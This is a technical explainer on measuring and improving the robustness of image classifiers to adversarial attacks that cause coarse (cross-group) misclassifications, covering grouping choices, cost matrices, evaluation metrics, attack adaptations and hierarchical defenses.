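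NC State's *AI Networks Are More Vulnerable to Malicious Attacks Than Previously Thought* describes another candidate, QuadAttacK. It makes a network rank several chosen classes at the top, in a chosen order, by solving a quadratic program in the space of features that enter the last layer. The logits are linear in those features, so the conditions for leaving a coarse group would be exact. The attacker would still have to find pixel changes that produce the required features.

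### Averages for a whole classifier

The minimum perturbation belongs to a single picture. To describe a whole classifier, Alkhouri and colleagues average it in *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*. Let $D_m$ be the set of pictures to which the classifier gives the fine class $m$, and let $r_{\text{untargeted}}$ and $r_{\text{coarse}}$ be the smallest perturbations for any error and for a coarse one. Global standard robustness, or GSR, and global coarse robustness, or GCR, are

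$$\text{GSR}(m) = \frac{1}{|D_m|} \sum_{x \in D_m} r_{\text{untargeted}}(x), \qquad \text{GCR}(m) = \frac{1}{|D_m|} \sum_{x \in D_m} r_{\text{coarse}}(x)$$

Averaging over all the classes gives one number of each kind for the classifier. Every class counts equally, however many images it has. The table shows the l-2 values for two networks with ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 groups are the six animals, the airplane with the ship, and the car with the truck. The Fashion-MNIST groups are trousers with dresses, the three kinds of footwear, and everything else.

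| Collection | GSR | GCR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.149 | 0.216 | 1.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.399 | 0.588 | 1.47 |

On average, then, a coarse error takes about one and a half times as much perturbation as an error of any kind. Individual pictures can differ widely from this average. The two minima are equal if the nearest wrong class is outside the group, but for other pictures the coarse minimum may be several times larger. With invented numbers, a GSR of 0.1 and a GCR of 0.2 could mean that every picture needs twice as much perturbation for a coarse error as for any error, or that half need three times as much and the other half need no more.

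Alkhouri and colleagues estimated the minima by running targeted l-2 PGD toward every class outside the group and keeping the smallest result. Both averages are therefore likely to be too high, and their ratio could be off in either direction. Unlike GSR, GCR also depends on the grouping. With the same CIFAR-10 network and a grouping that ignores what the classes depict, GCR fell to between 0.168 and 0.171, not far above the GSR of 0.149.

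## How much depends on the way classes are grouped?

Changing only the grouping can raise the share of errors that count as coarse misclassifications by more than half. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, the same altered pictures caused coarse errors in 42 per cent of cases under one grouping and 66 per cent under another. A figure for coarse robustness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which grouping the researchers chose and why.

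### Four bases for a grouping

People can group classes by what the labels mean, by how the objects look, by which classes a particular network finds similar, or by how much harm it does to confuse them.

Classes are usually grouped by meaning because such groups already exist. CIFAR-100 comes with twenty categories, and WordNet covers the classes of ImageNet. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) measures how close two labels are in WordNet by the inverse of the shortest path between them. On CIFAR-100, this measure shows two large blocks, animals and artificial objects. But it only gives a number for each pair of classes, so someone still has to decide where to divide the groups. Studies of coarse attacks on ImageNet have used between 11 and 558 groups.

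Ready-made categories can also group classes oddly. CIFAR-100 puts buses and streetcars in two different vehicle categories, so calling a bus a streetcar is a coarse misclassification. *BREEDS* (2020), which builds test collections out of ImageNet superclasses, examines an earlier set of 36 superclasses drawn from WordNet. Some are far broader than others, and two, "covering" and "commodity", share 49 ImageNet classes. A survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), points out that umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings". To avoid such problems, *BREEDS* modifies the hierarchy and has people check the resulting superclasses.

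Grouping by appearance would separate umbrellas from roofs, but appearance is harder to measure than meaning. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) applied five measures of semantic similarity and five of visual similarity to every pair of CIFAR-100 classes, then compared how the measures ranked the pairs. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the semantic rankings agreed with each other at 0.89 on average and the visual rankings at 0.17. The semantic measures were more likely to agree because all five use WordNet, while the visual ones ranged from pixel differences to the confusions of trained classifiers.

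Brust and Denzler found that classes with similar meanings tend to look alike, but there are many exceptions. Orchids and sunflowers are both flowers but look quite different. *Learning Representations For Images With Hierarchical Labels* (2020) gives an example of unrelated objects that look alike, an orange and a clock made to look like a basketball.

The similarities a network learns between classes can differ from both. Filus and colleagues found that networks represented toucans as similar to green mambas, and robins as similar to stages. They attributed such pairs to shared green markings and similar surroundings.

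Grouping classes by harm can conflict with all the other bases at once. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes a network that often misclassified a speed limit of 20 as 70. The two signs have the same kind of meaning, they look alike, and the network confuses them, so any of the first three bases would probably put them in one group. An attack that made the network classify a 20 sign as a 70 sign would then cause only a within-group error, although the car might accelerate to a dangerous speed. The same network often mistook a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign, which Gao and colleagues consider much less dangerous because both signs warn the driver to take care.

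### The same attack under four groupings

In *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks*, Alkhouri and colleagues tested one Fashion-MNIST network under four groupings of its classes. They based the first on where people wear each item. For the other three, they used t-SNE, PCA and UMAP to reduce the data to flat maps, on which similar items usually lie close together, and picked out the groups on each map by eye.

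The table gives the percentage of the network's coarse accuracy that each attack removed. It also gives the share of errors that would fall outside the correct group if an attack picked wrong classes at random. "Footwear" means sandals, sneakers and ankle boots.

| Basis | Groups | Random errors | MI-FGSM, untargeted | Coarse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the body | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt; footwear; trousers; dress; bag | 80% | 42.0% | 88.5% |
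| t-SNE | T-shirt, dress; pullover, coat, shirt; footwear; trousers; bag | 84% | 49.6% | 83.2% |
| PCA | T-shirt; trousers, dress; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker; bag, ankle boot | 87% | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| UMAP | T-shirt, pullover, coat; dress, shirt, footwear; trousers; bag | 71% | 66.4% | 88.2% |

The MI-FGSM perturbations are the same in every row, so the grouping alone changes the rate of coarse errors from 42 to 66 per cent. The number of groups also differs, with four for UMAP and five for the others. (The paper prints these numbers as three and four, perhaps because it numbers the groups from zero.) But this difference can't explain why UMAP has the highest rate, because its groups are larger and a random error is less likely to leave them.

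How often errors count as coarse depends on which classes are grouped together. The UMAP grouping separates shirts from T-shirts, pullovers and coats, so mistaking a shirt for a T-shirt is a coarse misclassification. Errors crossed between the UMAP groups almost as often as random errors would have, but under the other three groupings they did so far less often than chance.

A cluster of shirts, dresses and shoes is strange for a method meant to reflect similarity, and Alkhouri and colleagues may have misread the map or misprinted the groups. But the results fit the groups as printed. Their figures imply that even without an attack, coarse accuracy was only about 94.4 per cent under UMAP, compared with 97.3 per cent under the body grouping. The 66 per cent is best taken as the result for a poor grouping, and it doesn't show that grouping by appearance generally leads to more coarse errors.

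The coarse attack's results vary less, from 78 to 88 per cent, because it is designed to move a picture out of whatever group it is in. PCA was the hardest grouping for the coarse attack, but the untargeted attack caused more coarse errors under PCA than under t-SNE or the body grouping. Alkhouri and colleagues report averages over only 100 pictures, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

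They also adjusted the safety margin in their coarse attack until the attack removed about 90 per cent of coarse accuracy under each grouping. A margin of 10 was enough for the body and UMAP groupings, but t-SNE needed 15 and PCA 17, with larger perturbations. They conclude that designers could choose groupings that make a classifier harder to fool. However, regrouping changes only which errors count as coarse. It does not move the network's decision boundaries, so a shirt is as easy to turn into a T-shirt as before.

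### Searching for the best grouping

*On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, a conference paper from 2022, takes up the idea of choosing the grouping to suit the network. Alkhouri and colleagues first estimate how hard it is to turn each class into each other class. Let $G(m,n)$ be the average l-2 size of the smallest targeted perturbation that changes the label from $m$ to $n$, with $G(m,m) = 0$. For two groups $S_i$ and $S_j$, they average these costs over all pairs of classes:

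$$C(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|\,|S_j|} \sum_{m \in S_i} \sum_{n \in S_j} G(m,n)$$

When $i$ and $j$ are the same group, this is the average cost of an error within the group. The quality score of a grouping $T$ adds up the differences between the two kinds of cost:

$$\alpha(T) = \sum_{i \neq j} \big( C(i,j) - C(i,i) \big)$$

A good grouping has a high score, and every difference in the sum must be positive, which means that leaving a group takes more perturbation on average than moving within it.

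Suppose the toy classifier has these invented costs: 0.2 for turning one cat breed into the other, 0.6 for turning a minivan into a speed sign or the reverse, and 0.8 for turning a cat into either of those or the reverse. If the two cats form one group and the minivan and speed sign form the other, the within-group averages are 0.1 and 0.3, the between-group average is 0.8, and the score is (0.8 − 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.2. If the Persian is grouped with the minivan and the Siamese with the speed sign, the score drops to 0.4.

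The formula includes the zero cost of turning a class into itself, so the within-group average for the cats is 0.1, although the cost of changing breed is 0.2. Including the zeros halves the average for a pair and makes it zero for a single-class group, which favours small groups. The code behind the published results may treat the zeros differently, since neither of the best four-group solutions contains a single-class group.

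There are 9,330 ways to divide ten classes into three groups. Alkhouri and colleagues avoid checking them all by relocating one class at a time:

1. Start with any grouping and compute $C(i,j) - C(i,i)$ for every ordered pair of groups.
2. Find the pair with the smallest difference, ignoring pairs in which group $i$ has only one class.
3. Find the class in group $i$ that takes the least perturbation to turn into some class in group $j$, and move it to group $j$.
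4. If this grouping is new, record it. Otherwise, switch to a random grouping.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then return the highest-scoring recorded grouping whose differences are all positive.

On CIFAR-10 with three groups, the search's average score over five random starts was 0.59, the same as the best score found by brute force. The search took 2,139 rounds on average, whereas a random search without repeats would need about 4,665 tries to find the best grouping. With four groups, there are 34,105 possible groupings, and the search took 2,017 rounds. Alkhouri and colleagues report a match in all six cases they tried, but for Fashion-MNIST with five groups, their table gives an average score of 2,477.6 against a best of 7.11. That must be a misprint, so the published numbers confirm only five of the matches.

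For ten classes the search saves little time, because a computer can score 42,525 groupings quickly once it has $G$. Running the attacks to fill in $G$ takes more computation. They must cover every ordered pair of classes, and the number of pairs rises from 90 for ten classes to 999,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

### Which classes end up together

With three CIFAR-10 groups, the search put automobiles and trucks together in a group of their own, which contributed 0.38 of the total score of 0.59. It also put cats and ships in one group, which contributed only 0.03. With four groups, the result was much closer to a grouping by meaning:

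- automobile and truck
- airplane and ship
- dog and horse
- cat, bird, frog and deer

So the network may not treat cats and ships as especially similar. With only three groups, a class that fits none of them well must still be put in one, and the low score suggests that this happened to the ship. On Fashion-MNIST, the best division into four groups puts all the footwear together and T-shirts with pullovers and shirts, but also coats with bags.

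Alkhouri and colleagues also measured GCR, the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes a coarse error, under several fixed groupings. The table shows the results for networks with ordinary training. GSR, the same average for any error, does not depend on the grouping. It is 0.149 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.399 for the Fashion-MNIST network. The third column gives the share of random errors that would stay inside the group.

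| Collection | Groups | Random errors that stay | GCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | six animals; airplane, ship; car, truck | 38% | 0.216 |
| CIFAR-10 | airplane, bird; car, ship, truck; cat, dog; deer, frog, horse | 18% | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10 | airplane, car, bird, cat; deer, dog, frog; horse, ship, truck | 27% | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-10 | airplane, car, bird; cat, deer; dog, frog, horse; ship, truck | 18% | 0.168 |
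| Fashion-MNIST | trousers, dress; footwear; T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt, bag | 31% | 0.588 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt, shirt; trousers, coat, bag; pullover, dress; footwear | 18% | 0.467 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt, trousers, pullover; dress, coat, sandal; shirt, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | 27% | 0.424 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt, trousers, pullover; dress, coat; sandal, shirt, sneaker; bag, ankle boot | 18% | 0.421 |

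The last two groupings in each collection follow the data set's class numbering and have the lowest GCR. On CIFAR-10, GCR is 13 to 45 per cent above GSR, depending only on the grouping.

Group size explains some of this range, but not all of it. When all six animals form one group, an attacker who starts from a bird has only four classes to aim for, and so may have to change the image more. But the second and fourth CIFAR-10 groupings have groups of the same sizes, and GCR is 8 per cent higher for the one that puts cats with dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, the first and third groupings keep nearly the same share of random errors within groups, and their GCRs differ by 39 per cent.

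Alkhouri and colleagues say that these tests include the grouping with the highest quality score for each collection. But on CIFAR-10, neither of the top-scoring groupings they show is among the four tested. The table therefore supports grouping by meaning over grouping by class number, but it doesn't show that a higher quality score leads to a higher GCR.

Judging a network by groups derived from that same network would be circular. Suppose a tiny perturbation is enough to make a network call a cat a ship. The search is then more likely to group cats with ships, because errors that need only a small perturbation raise the quality score when they fall inside a group. With cats and ships in one group, turning a cat into a ship no longer counts as a coarse misclassification, so this flaw makes the network look more robust. Measuring GCR on new pictures would not help, since the decision boundaries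 stay the same. Two networks could also end up with different groupings, and their scores would not be comparable.

The search is more useful for diagnosis. A developer can compare its grouping with one fixed in advance and examine any pair that appears only in the search's grouping, such as coat and bag. Alkhouri and colleagues similarly interpret the pairing of cats and ships as a sign that classifiers may fail to capture which classes are related in meaning.

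### Grouping by harm

Research that focuses on the harm from misclassification mostly uses a cost matrix instead of groups. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) assign a cost to every ordered pair of classes, based on how much damage an attacker does by making the classifier mistake the first for the second. A grouping is the special case in which the cost is 0 within a group and 1 between groups.

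Weighting each kind of error separately can express distinctions that no grouping can. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies images of skin lesions and penalizes calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. If benign and malignant lesions were two groups, both errors would count equally as coarse misclassifications.

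Speed limits are also hard to group. Reading 60 as 70 or 70 as 80 may do little harm, but if every such pair has to share a group, 20 and 120 end up in the same group too. A cost matrix can instead assign small penalties to small errors and large penalties to large ones. Zhang and Evans do something similar for handwritten digits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the true digit and the false one. They had in mind a forger who alters the amount on a cheque.

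But someone has to choose the costs. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans made turning a vehicle into an animal ten times as costly as turning it into another vehicle, and they acknowledge that datasets like this one have no obvious real-world costs. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) also uses arbitrary values that seem plausible, and it treats the cost matrix as something an attacker may or may not know. An attacker may not know the grouping either, and one who guesses it wrongly may stop at a class that the defender considers harmless.

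Gao and colleagues weight errors using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity. This is better than inventing the weights, although people still have to judge the severity. The probabilities are less useful against an attacker, who can cause errors that are rare in ordinary driving.

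In some applications, hardly any errors are mild enough to ignore. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) builds a hierarchy of the things a car must recognise and finds that distance in the hierarchy reflects the severity of an error only to a limited degree. Most confusions between its legal categories lead directly to a breach of traffic rules, and the paper identifies only two cases in which a cautious estimate would be acceptable. Grouping those categories by harm would put nearly every one in its own group, so a coarse attack would be almost the same as an ordinary untargeted one.

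## How should robustness be measured when some errors matter more?

If coarse misclassifications are the errors that matter, the best single measure is coarse robust accuracy under an attack designed to push predictions out of the correct coarse group. Fine robust accuracy should be reported with it, because its true value is a lower bound on coarse robust accuracy for every possible grouping of the classes. Researchers also use the share of errors that keep the right coarse label and the average distance of errors in a label tree, but either can improve while coarse errors become more common. The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of measure. On one network, an ordinary untargeted attack made coarse robust accuracy look at least 17.7 percentage points higher than it was.

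### Comparing the measures

Fine robust accuracy is the share of attacked images to which the network still gives the correct fine label, and coarse robust accuracy is the share to which it still gives the correct coarse label. The within-group share is the percentage of fine errors that keep the correct coarse label.

Severity averages need a label tree, in which the fine classes are the leaves and the branching points are broader categories. The distance between two classes is usually the height of the lowest category that contains both. Suppose Persian and Siamese cats share the category "cats" one level up, while Persian cats and minivans share only the top of the tree, three levels up. The first pair is then at distance 1 and the second at distance 3.

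*Bidirectional Logits Tree* (2024), a paper on fine-grained classification, uses two averages of this distance. Mistake severity, $MS$, is the average over the errors alone. Hierarchical distance, $HD$, is the average over all images, with correct predictions at distance zero. If $F$ is the fine accuracy as a fraction, then

$$HD = (1-F) \cdot MS$$

Suppose three networks are each attacked on the same 100 images, and that a within-group error has distance 1 and a coarse error has distance 3.

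| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group errors | 20 | 42 | 0 |
| Coarse errors | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Fine robust accuracy | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| Coarse robust accuracy | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| Within-group share | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistake severity | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Hierarchical distance | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.75 |

Network A makes the fewest coarse errors, but only coarse robust accuracy ranks it first. Network B has a better within-group share and a lower mistake severity than A, yet it makes eight more coarse errors, because it makes 30 more errors overall. If $C$ is coarse accuracy and $w$ is the within-group share, both as fractions, then

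$$C = F + (1-F)\,w$$

Comparing $w$ between two networks therefore makes sense only when their fine accuracies are about equal. *H²EDL* (2026) makes such a comparison on FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of aircraft photographs. Its method and an ordinary classifier had almost the same fine accuracy, but the method got the manufacturer right in 46.2 per cent of its errors, against 38.9 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The images in that comparison were not attacked, and networks often differ a great deal in fine accuracy under attack.

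Network C beats A on hierarchical distance despite making five more coarse errors. That result also depends on the shape of the tree. If coarse errors had distance 5 instead of 3, A would be ahead, with a score of 1.20 to C's 1.25. In *Hier-COS*, Sani and Anand (2025) similarly criticise both averages as hard to compare across trees. They add that the averages have to be read alongside fine accuracy and can conflict with it.

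Averaging hierarchical distance over a network's top 20 predictions is worse still, because the average does not depend on their order. On CIFAR-100, Sani and Anand compared the best possible order with its reverse. Both score 2.06, although the first has a fine accuracy of 100 per cent and the second has 0 per cent.

Under attack, the within-group share and mistake severity depend on which errors the attacker chooses to cause, so neither has a single true value for a given network and budget. An attacker who alters only the images that can be pushed out of their group gets a within-group share of zero, while one who settles for the nearest wrong class may get a high share on the same network. Coarse robust accuracy does have a single true value for a given budget, which is the share of images for which no allowed change makes the coarse label wrong.

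Hierarchical distance does have a well-defined worst case, which is the greatest distance the attacker can reach for each image, averaged over all images. Let $R_0$ be fine robust accuracy, $R_1$ the robust accuracy for groups one level up, and so on, in a tree of height $H$ whose fine classes all lie at the same depth. Each level that the attacker can leave adds one to the greatest distance, so

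$$HD_{\text{worst}} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{H-1} (1 - R_\ell)$$

If robust accuracy is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 at three levels, the average worst-case distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Reporting robust accuracy at every level therefore gives the average worst-case distance and also shows at which level the network fails.

Coarse robust accuracy can hide failures in small groups when other groups are much larger. Suppose there are 95 benign skin lesions and 5 malignant ones, and an attack makes the network call every malignant lesion benign. Coarse robust accuracy could still be 95 per cent. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses coarse accuracy as its main safety measure and guards against this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that is high only if the classifier does well on every class. Reporting coarse robust accuracy separately for each group is simpler,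 and in this example would give zero for the malignant lesions.

### Bounds on coarse robust accuracy

An attacker can't make the coarse label wrong without also making the fine class wrong. Write $F^*$ and $C^*$ for the true fine and coarse robust accuracies, and $C_a$ for the coarse accuracy that remains after some attack $a$. The attack may have missed some coarse errors, so

$$F^* \le C^* \le C_a$$

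An attack gives only the upper end of this bracket. Measured fine robust accuracy is an upper bound on $F^*$, so it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on $C^*$. For example, if $F^*$ were 30 per cent and $C^*$ were 40 per cent, a weak attack might leave a measured fine accuracy of 50 per cent, which is above $C^*$.

A guaranteed lower bound requires a proof that no change within the budget can make an image's class wrong. Croce and Hein tested a network that had such a proof for 93.32 per cent of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. AutoAttack reduced its fine accuracy to 93.96 per cent, so its true fine robust accuracy lies between the two. Its coarse robust accuracy is at least 93.32 per cent, however someone groups the digits. In 2020, Croce and Hein considered provable defences uncompetitive on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. Without a proof, fine accuracy under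 a strong attack is the best available estimate of the lower bound.

The choice of attack can make a large difference to measured coarse accuracy. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network of Kumano and colleagues, coarse accuracy was 43.1 per cent after the best untargeted attack and 25.4 per cent after the full targeted search. The untargeted figure is therefore at least 17.7 points too high, since the targeted search may also have missed some coarse errors.

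Even the 43.1 per cent came from conditions that favoured the untargeted attacks. Kumano and colleagues let these attacks continue until the coarse label changed, and used cross-entropy, the best of four losses they tried. With the untargeted margin loss, the figure was 47.6 per cent, 22.2 points above the targeted result. The margin loss was worse than cross-entropy at changing the coarse label on all four of their networks.

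For fine classes, by contrast, the margin loss was the stronger of the two by about four points on average in Croce and Hein's tests. The difference may arise because the margin loss keeps raising the score of the strongest wrong class even after the label has changed. If that class is Siamese cat, the attack pushes the picture further into the cat category. A better attack on fine classes can therefore be a worse test of coarse robustness, but Kumano and colleagues did not report the fine accuracies needed to check this on the same networks.

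### What the standard attacks would need

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them produces any wrong fine class. Two use APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One of these is untargeted, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for a small perturbation and also targets nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

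The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered picture. Croce and Hein chose targeted APGD because it left lower fine accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was 12.5 points. The same choice does not make AutoAttack a good coarse attack, because several of the nine classes may belong to the true group. To measure coarse robustness, a tester would have to make these changes:

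- Choose the nine highest-ranked classes outside the true group.
- Keep attacking a picture after its label has changed from Persian cat to Siamese.
- Compare the target's logit with the strongest logit in the group. The existing targeted loss compares it only with the true class's logit.
- Make FAB account for every class in the group. It now considers only the boundary between the target and the true class, and another cat class may still lead on the far side of that boundary.

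Relabelling the pictures that AutoAttack produces would again give only an upper bound on coarse accuracy under attack, and possibly a loose one. An attack counts as a success even if the classifier only mistakes the picture for another class in the same group.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* changes how the nine targets are chosen. MALT takes the 100 classes with the highest logits and computes for each class $i$

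$$s_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_i\|}$$

This is the earlier estimate of the distance to a class boundary, with pixel gradients instead of templates. MALT attacks the nine classes with the smallest values. On two ImageNet pictures that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded with classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. In the paper's tests, it matched every AutoAttack success and added several more. It needs about 1,900 passes through the network per picture, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

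A coarse version would have to remove the true group before it selects the 100 candidates. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so all 100 candidates for a picture of a dog could otherwise be canines. It would also have to rank targets by how hard it is to overtake the whole group $S$. A natural score for an outside class $t$ is

$$s_t = \max_{l \in S} \frac{z_l - z_t}{\|\nabla z_l - \nabla z_t\|}$$

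In a classifier with straight boundaries, this score is never larger than the true l-2 distance. In the earlier two-input example, the score is 2.00 for class $C$ and 1.48 for class $D$. The true distances are 2.06 and 1.48, so the score correctly ranks $D$ first. MALT already computes a gradient for every class in CIFAR-100, which has only 100, so a coarse version would need no extra gradients there. This variant appears to be untested.

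Recent work has also made untargeted attacks nearly as strong as targeted ones, but again for fine classes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's attack, presented in April 2026 in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, starts with cross-entropy and then switches to AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss. The best version also spends its first few steps moving away from the class ranked tenth. On one CIFAR-100 network, it reduced fine accuracy to 38.94 per cent in 215 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,241 seconds to reach 38.81 per cent.

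Such an attack can match a targeted one on fine classes even if it always moves the image to the nearest class in the same group as the true class, so this result doesn't show that the attack is good at causing coarse errors. To make it better at causing them, a tester could start with the total group probability loss and then switch to a rescaled version of the max margin loss.

In the 2026 results, the newer CIFAR-100 network has a fine robust accuracy of about 39 per cent, which is higher than the coarse robust accuracy of Kumano and colleagues' network at the same l-infinity budget of 8/255. Fine robust accuracy is approximately a lower bound on coarse robust accuracy, so the newer network's coarse robust accuracy is probably at least 39 per cent. We don't know how much an untargeted attack would overestimate it.

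### What benchmarks report

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, is the standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to the MALT paper. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) says it lists two robustness figures for each of more than 120 defences: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy. AutoAttack counts any wrong fine class as a success, so its figure is a fine robust accuracy. The leaderboard may have changed since 2022, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 tests of RobustBench networks also give only fine accuracy. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to report coarse robust accuracy.

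Individual papers come closer. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* evaluates attacks separately on 8 coarse groups and 393 fine classes, and adapts DeepFool and PGD to each level for comparison. In one example, the attack changes a picture's coarse label from "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's attention from a car to the person inside it.

Papers on hierarchical classification report the severity of mistakes, but usually not under attack. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports fine-label accuracy, mistake severity and hierarchical distance for CLIP. Its method made fewer severe mistakes than the alternatives on four of five datasets. The same scores could be computed on attacked images, but low severity on ordinary images doesn't show how far from the correct label an attacker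 could push the prediction.

### Classifiers with unknown labels

A tester who doesn't know a classifier's list of labels can't compute fine accuracy in the usual way. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) encountered this problem with Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*. When they gave it an altered picture of a basenji, a breed of dog, it returned labels such as "dog". The usual rule counts this as an error, but the label is correct, and the service may not have "basenji" on its list.

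One proposal is to count an attack as successful only if the prediction is unrelated in meaning to the true label. An attack would succeed if the classifier labeled a mug as a turnip, but not if it labeled the mug as a cup. This criterion is close to coarse misclassification, but a person judges whether the labels are related, so nobody has to define groups for an unknown list of labels.

Zhao and colleagues made targeted attacks on a combination of four ImageNet networks and tested the resulting pictures on the service. They used 400 pictures and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The service returned up to ten labels per picture, and one judge checked whether any label was related to the true label or to the attacker's target. The table shows the results for the strongest of three attacks.

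| Service | Success condition | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | No label related to the truth | 31.5% | 62.5% |
| Label detection | No label related to the truth | 9.75% | 35.0% |
| Object detection | Some label related to the target | 0% | 19.25% |
| Label detection | Some label related to the target | 0% | 6.25% |

Of the 27.5 points separating object detection from label detection, 21.75 were there before the attack, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that object detection is much easier to mislead. Object detection also returned only 2.6 labels per unaltered picture on average, compared with almost ten for label detection, so it had fewer chances to return a related one. Requiring every label to be unrelated is also stricter than requiring a coarse misclassification, which concerns only the classifier's first choice.

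Uploading the pictures and capturing the service's answers took 27 hours of manual work. With a single judge, we can't tell how often people would disagree about which labels are related. They might disagree about an example from Zhao and colleagues, in which the service labeled a picture of an espresso with "tableware" and similar terms. These labels are related to the cup but not to the coffee, so whether the attack succeeded depends on which of those matters.

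An earlier experiment in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed each attacked picture to five people, together with the network's prediction. The ordinary error rate was 92.0 per cent, but it fell to 76.8 per cent after a correction for predictions that people accepted. In one example, the network called a jeep an ambulance in a picture that contained a red cross. People may accept some labels that a fixed grouping would treat as wrong, because many pictures contain more than one thing.

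Two lists of labels can also be connected without human judgement. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, attacked networks whose classes did not appear on the attacker's own list. They first passed ordinary pictures from their own classes through the other network and recorded the labels it returned. If it often labelled lizards as snakes, for example, they could make a picture look more like a lizard to their own network in the hope that the other would return "snake". For this pair of classes, their better attack produced "snake" in 56.5 per cent of attempts on average and an error of any kind in 69.8 per cent.

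When the target was a dog, Inkawhich and colleagues accepted either of the two dog classes on the other network's list. This is a coarse condition in reverse, since the picture has to enter a group instead of leaving one. The attack produced one of the two dog classes in 69.2 per cent of attempts and some error in 75.4 per cent. When they used boats to imitate large vehicles, 59.9 per cent of attempts caused an error, but only 2.1 per cent produced the intended class. Judged by error rate alone, the two attacks would look about equally useful to the attacker.

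A tester could use the same kind of table to measure coarse robustness. The labels that an unfamiliar classifier gives to ordinary pictures of cats would count as acceptable answers for cats. But these labels would include any systematic mistakes, so a person would still have to check them.

### Do within-group errors count as failures?

Some researchers treat all misclassifications alike. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies attacks that use written words to mislead CLIP and larger vision-language models built on it. The wrong label often differs from the attacker's word, and the paper counts these cases as successes too. It argues that any misclassification could be harmful in a critical setting, such as mistaking one road sign for another.

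A more general argument for this view is that a change a person can barely see should not change the classifier's answer, even from one cat breed to another. Testers also rarely know all the ways people will use a classifier. High fine robust accuracy gives protection under any grouping of the classes, whereas high coarse robust accuracy gives protection only under the grouping the tester chose.

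Zhao and colleagues reply, in effect, that security depends on what the attacker gains. They describe someone who alters photographs of a bedroom to keep large-scale classifiers from recognizing the inside of a home. If a classifier then returns "living room", the fine label is wrong but the attack has achieved nothing. The road sign example also fits this reply. Mistaking one sign for another is dangerous because the two signs call for different actions, which is a reason to put them in different groups rather than to treat a confusion between two cat breeds as equally serious.

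Within-group errors are still failures, and a tester who doesn't know how people will use a classifier should put fine robust accuracy first. But even the newer CIFAR-100 network assigns the wrong fine class to about 61 per cent of images under attack, and its fine score doesn't show how many of those errors would be dangerous. When the use is known, the tester should fix the grouping before running any attacks and report both fine and coarse robust accuracy, each measured under an attack designed to cause that kind of error.

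## Can a classifier be built or trained to resist coarse misclassification?

Ordinary adversarial training protects coarse labels to some extent, and there is little firm evidence that designs made specifically to protect them do much better. The repeated targeted attack left a network with standard training with no correct coarse labels on CIFAR-100, while networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES kept about 25 to 30 per cent correct, even though neither method uses the coarse groups. The largest gains reported for a specialised design under this attack are 7 to 11 percentage points on small collections, and at least some of that comes from an uneven comparison.

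### A separate network for every group

Ma and colleagues split the task among several networks and call the result a hierarchically adversarially robust network, or HAR. One of them, the coarse network, assigns a probability to each group. Each group also has its own fine network, which assigns probabilities only to the classes in that group. For a fine class $y$ in group $z$, HAR multiplies the two numbers:

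$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid x, z)$$

If the coarse network gives "cats" 0.9 and the cat network gives "Persian" 0.7, Persian cat gets their product, 0.63. HAR returns the fine class with the largest product.

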